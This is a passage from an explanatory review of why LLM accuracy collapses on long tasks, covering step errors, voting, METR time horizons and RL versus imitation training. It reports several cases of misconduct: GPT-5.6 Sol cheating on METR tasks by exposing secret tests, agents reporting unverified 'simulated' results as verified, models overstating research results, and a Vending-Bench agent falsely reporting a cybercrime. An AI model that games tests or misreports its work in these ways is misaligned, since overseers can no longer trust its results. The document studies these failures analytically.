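Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may be responsible, since rewarding correct answers could weaken the tendency to continue a text in its existing style. The models may instead have worked out each turn afresh, since the software removed their earlier thinking from the record and their new thinking did not refer to previous answers.

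The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a further test shows that working afresh could be enough. Models without thinking also lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Limiting the history this way suits a running total, which depends only on the latest value, but would fail in a task that needs a detail from fifty turns earlier. Telling models to recheck the whole sum in every turn worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

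Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one reply. Each model received a whole list of words at once, and its score was the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

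Setting s to 80% in the horizon formula converts these counts into error rates. GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected mistake in about 9,800 steps, and Claude's to one in about 1,900. But mistakes are unusually easy to avoid when adding a list, because a solver can take the numbers in any order and check subtotals along the way. A harder version asked models to multiply a chain of small matrices, where the order matters. Models that didn't write out their working could not multiply even two matrices, and letting models think before answering again improved results greatly.

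### A cliff instead of a slope

The shape of the p^t curve also doesn't match many of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 80% of Apple's seven-disk towers. With a constant error rate per step, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved almost none.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found similar drops in three tasks that repeat one operation: shifting each letter of a string to the next in the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics. They tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, though not all of them on every task. Independent errors that were equally likely at each step could not explain any of the 19 sets of results. Accuracy stayed high for short strings, then fell steeply at lengths that ranged from 7 to 344.

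For accuracy to fall off such a cliff, the error rate per step must increase as the task gets longer. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce the cliff. If some problems were harder than others at every length, the model would fail the hard ones early and keep solving the easy ones, so average accuracy would fall more gradually than p^t.

Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli proposed a reason in *A model of errors in transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Transformers, the networks behind language models, choose each token by weighting every earlier token by its relevance, a mechanism called attention. In a long sum, only a few digits matter at any moment, but the network also gives a little weight to the others, and over a long text these stray contributions add up.

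Their model makes four assumptions:

- For a given prompt, the language model behaves like a small network that would do the task perfectly if its settings were not slightly off. The settings are the same at every length.
- The network writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error passes a threshold. It rounds smaller errors away by choosing the nearest token.
- The largest error in an answer is random. It can point in a few directions, which roughly correspond to the plausible wrong tokens, and its size in each direction follows a bell curve.
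- The typical size of that error grows in proportion to the length of the task, c.

Two numbers then determine the accuracy: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions, q. The accuracy is the probability that q random draws from a standard bell curve have squares adding up to less than q / (r × c²). When q is 2, this simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)).

The table compares this formula, with r set at 0.0001, with a p^t curve that matches it at 100 steps.

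| Steps | Threshold model | p^t |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16.0% |

Accuracy falls from the first step under the p^t curve, but under the threshold model it barely falls until the accumulated error is large enough to change a token, and then it drops quickly. The threshold model also allows errors to be correlated. The network uses the same slightly wrong parameters throughout an answer, so a fault in how it handles an early token can keep causing errors later.

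Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with thinking on. The tasks included reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying long numbers by 7,869. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write the first c moves for ten disks with shuffled labels, which made a memorised solution useless. The prompt supplied a rule for choosing the disk: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The formula described this fall well, and it also described the fall for list reversal, which involves no problem-solving.

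The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. When they made it follow a single digit-by-digit procedure, its results fitted the curve.

However, the formula's good fit does not establish the cause, because it fitted about equally well under the assumption that errors grow with the square root of the length instead. Hou and colleagues also found that four different formulas described their cliffs comparably well, and they leave the mechanism open. A prompt experiment supports the attention explanation more directly. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers written as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place and should make the relevant digits easier to pick out. Flash then did better than the stronger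 Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also supplied a different way to multiply, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

### A million moves without a mistake

If rare slips cause the failures, catching each slip should prevent them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the disks' current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and the software put that position into the next prompt.

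The software collected several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is

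p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of finishing the tower without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes on every move raises it to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

The system completed all the moves without an error, but the wrong answers in the voting were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding suspect answers reduced these shared errors.

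This result shows that p^t limits a single uncorrected attempt, and that a system can exceed that limit without a more accurate model. The system may even count as the redesign LeCun asked for, although the change is in the software around the network. But people supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task, so the result is no evidence that the system can plan. Voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with the running sum, however, perhaps because every vote came from the same error-filled record.

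### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting makes errors more likely if the model is wrong more than half the time and keeps giving the same wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer reaches a three-vote lead first only 23% of the time, and a ten-vote lead first less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé found a few unusually hard steps in Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap sides. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping it made almost no mistakes on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The chance of completing a task is the product of the accuracies at each step, so a single step with 20% accuracy caps it at 20%.

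In most of these errors, the model chose a correct move but wrote out the new board incorrectly, typically by leaving one red checker out of a long row. GPT-5.2 instead tended to add an extra blue checker. Each request contained only the current board, so the next request started from the faulty board and the model could not detect the mistake.

With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its reply began with that move, 74% when it began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two moves earlier. Making correct moves first seems to help the model, much as a record full of errors harms it in the running sum.

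Pushkin and Abbé built their method, LEAD, around this effect. It first collects several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that conflicts with a move already made, then takes a vote among the rest. With 11 checkers of each colour, o4-mini completed 76% of puzzles with ordinary voting and 100% with LEAD. With 12 checkers, completion rose from 16% to 56%, and with 13 it rose from 0% to 76%. LEAD's higher score with 13 checkers than with 12 may be partly chance, since each figure comes from 50 runs.

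The improvement requires more computation. With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about seven million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. It can also miss an error if all the first answers are the same wrong move. To make this less likely on the largest puzzle given to GPT-5.2, LEAD needed 70 first answers instead of 17.

### Is a failure of execution a failure of reasoning?

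Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and execution as carrying them out, and they argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. The Tower of Hanoi fits their view well. Models know the method and get most of the moves right, and a small model got through a million moves once software caught its errors. Models also have trouble reversing long lists, but nobody would conclude that a model that reverses short lists perfectly doesn't understand reversing.

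Good arguments also support the opposite view. One false line invalidates a proof, so getting each step right is part of reasoning. A good reasoner would also expect to make mistakes and check the steps most likely to go wrong. Someone who has grasped a rule can apply it wherever it comes up, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same move depended on where its reply began, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have switched methods as numbers got longer. These failures look less like random slips than like the lack of a single general procedure, the weakness Marcus has long attributed to neural networks.

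The execution account is more convincing for the towers, where the method is known and each move is easy. It does not work for every puzzle on which Apple reported a collapse. River Crossing with three pairs takes only eleven crossings, so a model that got each one right 99% of the time would solve it in about 90% of attempts. To fail 95% of the time, it would have to get about one crossing in four wrong, which is not a small error rate. The solver also has to find the plan in that puzzle, so a failure of reasoning is the more likely explanation there.

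## Do errors compound when agents work for hours or days?

A long running sum repeats one easy step, but an agent that writes software or runs a business has to do many different things, and its mistakes may be fatal, harmless or easy to repair. If small errors compound in this kind of work too, success should fall at a predictable rate as tasks get longer. The most data on this comes from the evaluation group METR, which tests agents on tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

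### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, a misreading that one of the measure's main creators corrected in a post for METR (2026).

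The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to work as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes about six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

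P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

When the task length t equals the 50% horizon h, the chance of success is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is far below the 50% horizon when β is small.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
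| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figure, published in June (METR, 2026), counts cheating as failure, and counting it in other ways gives very different horizons. The other figures predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Horizons have grown fast on any of these measures. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 131 days among models released since 2023.

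METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its tasks are long enough to test the best models. Version 1.1 of its task suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take between two and 32 hours.

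Errors of this size also bias the results upward. A task can end up in the longest group because somebody overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than labeled. Correcting for this might lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

### Failure as radioactive decay

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The minutes are those a person would need. The formula is the one for step accuracy with minutes in place of steps. If H is the agent's 50% horizon, then

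P(success) = (1/2)^(t / H).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took this pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The evidence in 2025 was suggestive at best. Ord drew decay curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, while using one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord did not make a formal statistical comparison, but listed it as future work.

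### Twelve hours at 50%, seventy minutes at 80%

If agents fail at a constant rate during a task, each agent's 50% horizon should be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came reasonably close in the data Ord used, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a ratio of about 10.

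A larger ratio means that the agent fails more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate for this reason. What changed Ord's mind was a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton (2026), which used a more flexible formula from the study of survival times:

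P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^k).

λ sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The ratio between the two horizons is 3.1^(1/k), or about 6.6 when k is 0.6. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

This table compares the three formulas for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses the slope that matches Claude Opus 4.6.

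| Time a person needs | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Hamilton suggests that an agent that has survived the early part of a task may be overcoming problems as they arise. That would be good news about long tasks, but the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has other possible causes. Part of it comes from errors in the task lengths, and METR's correction for those lowers the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 from 10 to 6. Much of the rest comes from failures on very easy tasks. When METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, for a ratio of a little over 4. An agent that can do half a day's work but sometimes fails a ten-minute task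 is brittle in the ordinary sense, and those short failures have little to do with compounding errors.

Mixing easy and hard tasks would also produce a large ratio, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 80% at 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours, a ratio of 4.5. A fitted curve would show the failure rate falling over time, even though it doesn't fall in any of the tasks.

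METR's data contain strong evidence of such a mixture. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of those tasks, six attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So near an agent's horizon, the result depends more on which task it gets than on bad luck during the attempt. METR records only whether an attempt passed, so nobody has directly observed the failure rate falling during a task. Hamilton and Ord infer the fall by comparing tasks of different lengths.

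The lower k for people could mean they correct their mistakes better. But METR's human results combine people of different abilities, which lowers k just as combining tasks does. The data also don't settle how reliable agents are on short tasks. Hamilton's formula and METR's curve fit about equally well overall, but Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's curve. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't tell from these results how long a task to give it.

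### One misread delivery

Pass rates don't show how a long run goes wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run, with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to email suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs.

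Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, averaged $907 and also had a run without a sale.

The failed runs usually began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, but the goods arrived later that day. Waiting for the next email would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then found that a $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages describing the commands it was going to use without issuing them.

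In these runs, the business failed because of a single false belief rather than an accumulation of small errors. Almost nothing the agent did afterwards corrected that belief. The self-conditioning found in running sums may have contributed, since an agent that has written fifty messages about a failed business is likely to write another, but Backlund and Petersson did not test for it.

The paper examined whether the agents stopped selling because they had run out of memory. Each agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across nine models, the day memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.17). Nine averages of five runs each can't rule out a modest effect, but a full memory is unlikely to be the main cause.

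*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and concluded that independent compounding of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. According to the paper, long runs tend to end either well or in a catastrophic derailment that nobody can yet predict reliably. Its main example of this split is Vending-Bench, so the evidence for the split is narrower than the size of the survey suggests.

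The split is also compatible with Ord's original idea, because if an agent derails at a constant rate and never recovers, its runs will fall into the same two groups. The split is evidence against the idea that an agent's work gets slightly worse with every step.

The models tested in Vending-Bench all date from February 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The benchmark's makers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports on an August 2026 test with competing machines, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition changes the task, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable. It's also impossible to tell from an average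 whether some of Claude Opus 5's runs still derailed or all of them were mediocre.

### Early mistakes and unused evidence

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and find the earliest mistake in each that led to the final failure. That mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, and invented facts or results started 26%.

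In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified. Agents or tools noticed that something was wrong in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

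A constant failure rate doesn't easily explain why the mistakes come so early. At a constant rate, half of the fatal mistakes would fall in the first 18% of a run only if about 98% of all runs failed. The early timing fits better with planning being the risky part of the work. However, a failed run can continue long after its fatal mistake, which makes the mistake look earlier relative to the run's length.

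The figures on unused evidence need more caution, because the study includes only failed runs. A team that noticed the evidence and corrected its mistake would often have succeeded and so been left out. The figures therefore don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. No human checked Claude's judgements for the study, although the step Claude chose was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs that had one. Most of the runs were also short, typically 33 steps in one group and nine in the other, which is far less than a day's work.

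### Visible errors and a forgotten lock

Newer models do recover from mistakes when they get feedback that they have made one. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents, all with the same coding harness, into a shared survival game for seven hours. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Every agent that ran out of food later found some and ate it. Every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the weaker models, had 468 attempts rejected.

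The agents did worse when nothing in the game signalled an omission. A house takes hundreds of trips to build, and the game shows a running count of its 37 pieces. The same page of the guide describes a door lock, which needs only two units of wood and one of stone but isn't included in the count. Five agents finished a house. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted the lock, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved on to other things when the count reached 37.

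Lin and colleagues treat this as the loss of a detail over a long task. That may be right, but two agents in a single run are weak evidence, and the agents may have chosen to spend their time on other things. Their instructions were to read the guide and play their characters, not to complete every item the researchers scored.

Agents can also avoid compounding errors by writing programs to do repetitive work. A model that writes a loop once and tests it doesn't have to get the same step right several hundred times. Gemini 4 Argon finished and locked its house with 1,935 actions in the whole game, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and placed a single piece. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to programs that the stronger agents wrote, but they did not measure how much the programs contributed, so some of the gap may come from better planning.

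### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Some failures attributed to agents were caused by the systems running them. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched all 58 runs of one hand-built agent team for a crash in which the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. They found it in 26 runs. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and the dataset recorded it as the team's mistake. The count comes from a plain text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

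Critics have also suspected that METR's harness holds models back. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in the coding products people use, such as Claude Code. The objection is weaker after a later edit to the post, which adds that METR had tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference.

Errors in the other direction can be much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, its trial submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3-hour horizon. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

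METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest depends on the assumption that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. The highest includes credit for work the model never did. A model that copies the answer to a 20-hour task skips all the steps at which an error could have compounded, so its success is no evidence that it can stay on track for 20 hours. The middle figure is poorly supported because excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

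Training on the test tasks could raise a model's score even if the model doesn't cheat during the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 stood, contained only 14 tasks with publicly known topics. A company could prepare its model for those topics, perhaps without meaning to. When METR removed every public task, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is just good at the few that caused the drop. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a 12-hour figure can depend on a few tasks.

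### Long work with a checker and research without one

Some AI work in 2026 was much longer than METR's tasks, and a computer could check it. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

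Without a checker, errors would compound in such a proof. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, a wrong line adds only the time needed to find a replacement. Lean is also a stronger safeguard than the voting that allowed a small model to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

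Software has weaker checks, but they still catch many errors. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A compiler automatically rejects many kinds of faulty code, and the original program shows how the new one should behave. Neither guarantees that every line is right, but they let an agent find and fix many of its mistakes without a person pointing them out.

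Open-ended research offers much less help of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. An experiment can show whether a finished idea works, but there is no compiler-like check to show early on whether an idea is worth pursuing. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups, a kind of error a proof checker would reject.

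The contrast fits the view that long tasks fail when mistakes go unrepaired, but it is not a controlled comparison. An engineer supervised the translation, and Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Both projects are also known because they succeeded, and similar ones that failed may have gone unreported. The research task may also have been harder for a reason unrelated to errors. Unlike the translation, it required a new idea, and an agent could fail to think of a better training method without making any mistakes.

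## Does reinforcement training make the models more brittle or less?

Reasoning models fail in some of the ways that critics described in game-playing agents, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. A model may already be brittle after pretraining, or become brittle while learning from example answers. The critics' objections apply to reinforcement learning only if it causes the brittleness or fails to remove it.

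We can't tell from a finished model's accuracy whether reinforcement training made it more or less brittle, because every stage of training contributes to that accuracy. Two models can also reach the same score but differ in robustness. *MidTool* (2026) compared models with and without extra practice using software tools before reinforcement learning. Both groups earned similar rewards by the end of reinforcement learning, but the models with extra practice did clearly better on outside tests.

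Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on both familiar and altered tasks, is more informative. Apple's comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 comes close, but R1 also learned from worked examples. Reinforcement learning might explain why Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not copy their own earlier mistakes, but nobody tested those models without reinforcement learning. Direct comparisons give mixed results. In one well-known experiment, reinforcement learning made a model better at following changed rules, and in another it made a model much worse at using renamed tools.

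### A card game and a walk through New York

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, some SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

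In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, with a queen, 2, 3 and 4, the expression 10 + 2 + 3 × 4 = 24 works under the training rule. Under the test rule, the same expression equals 26, so the model has to find another, such as 12 × 2 × (4 − 3).

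The second task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to answer with relative ones, such as "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw, switching from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives percentages on the altered tasks, which for the navigation tasks with relative directions are the percentages of individual steps that were correct.

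| Altered task | Starting point | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
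| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Imitation training made the model brittle. The model could initially use relative directions in text, but training it to imitate examples with compass directions almost eliminated that ability. Reinforcement learning improved every score, though by only three or four points with new card values.

These gains depended on the set-up. The model could make several attempts at each problem, with feedback after each one. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the altered card game by 5.99 points when it had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 when it had one. Reinforcement learning also failed without imitation training first, because the base model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. It also could not fix a model that had already had too much imitation training. That model kept applying the old rule.

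Later studies question whether imitation is inherently worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the examples in Chu and colleagues' experiment did not contain long written reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation training can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suggest one reason for the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from many of its own attempts at each problem, whereas an imitation dataset often has far fewer solutions. When they gave imitation training as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, it generalised much better. When they matched the total number of attempts, imitation training generalised as well as reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement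 learning's advantage may therefore come from the amount and variety of practice, which also determined how well CoinRun agents handled new levels.

### The same tools under new names

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect in a text simulation of household chores, such as putting a plate on a coffee table. During training, the agent walked to a drawer by calling a tool named Go. One test renamed this tool NavigateTo. A harder test also merged 13 tools into five, so the agent had to call ReceptacleControl and choose "navigate_to" as the action. The chores stayed the same, and the prompt listed the current tools.

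After reinforcement learning with a harness that gave only a one-line description of each tool, the agent completed 2.7% of chores in the harder test, 10.8 percentage points below the same model without that training. The agent had learned the chores well under the original names, so the training had made it both more capable and more brittle. The test was reasonably fair, because the simulator rejected calls in the old format and told the agent the format was invalid.

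The loss was smaller when the harness described the tools more fully and listed the valid ones at each step. Supplying that information only after training helped less than supplying it throughout. The list of valid tools comes from the simulator, however, and a real workplace may have no equivalent.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem. When a tool called search_map_coordinates was renamed search_for_map_coordinates, an agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new name straight away. At other times it called the tool by its old name, as agents trained by imitation also did.

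An agent can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), certain superficial cues in the training prompts usually appeared alongside tasks that needed a particular tool. The agents learned to respond to the cue, and needless tool calls rose by up to 39% when it appeared in tasks that didn't need the tool. A reward that also judged whether each call was necessary largely removed the habit without lowering performance, so the fault came from what the original reward left out.

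Models that work with images show a similar trade-off. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed a false caption before questions about pictures. This substantially lowered the accuracy of five open models that other teams had trained from the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised ordinary accuracy but could reduce robustness to misleading text. Adding misleading examples to the training made the models more robust. Commercial models were also more robust, so the weakness is probably not inherent in reinforcement learning.

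### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at using what it has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

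pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With ten attempts, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A larger k can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%. But with 50 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the trained model solves only six.

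Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual problems. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved by one small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B, over the course of training on 2,000 competition-level maths problems. The new problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
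|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
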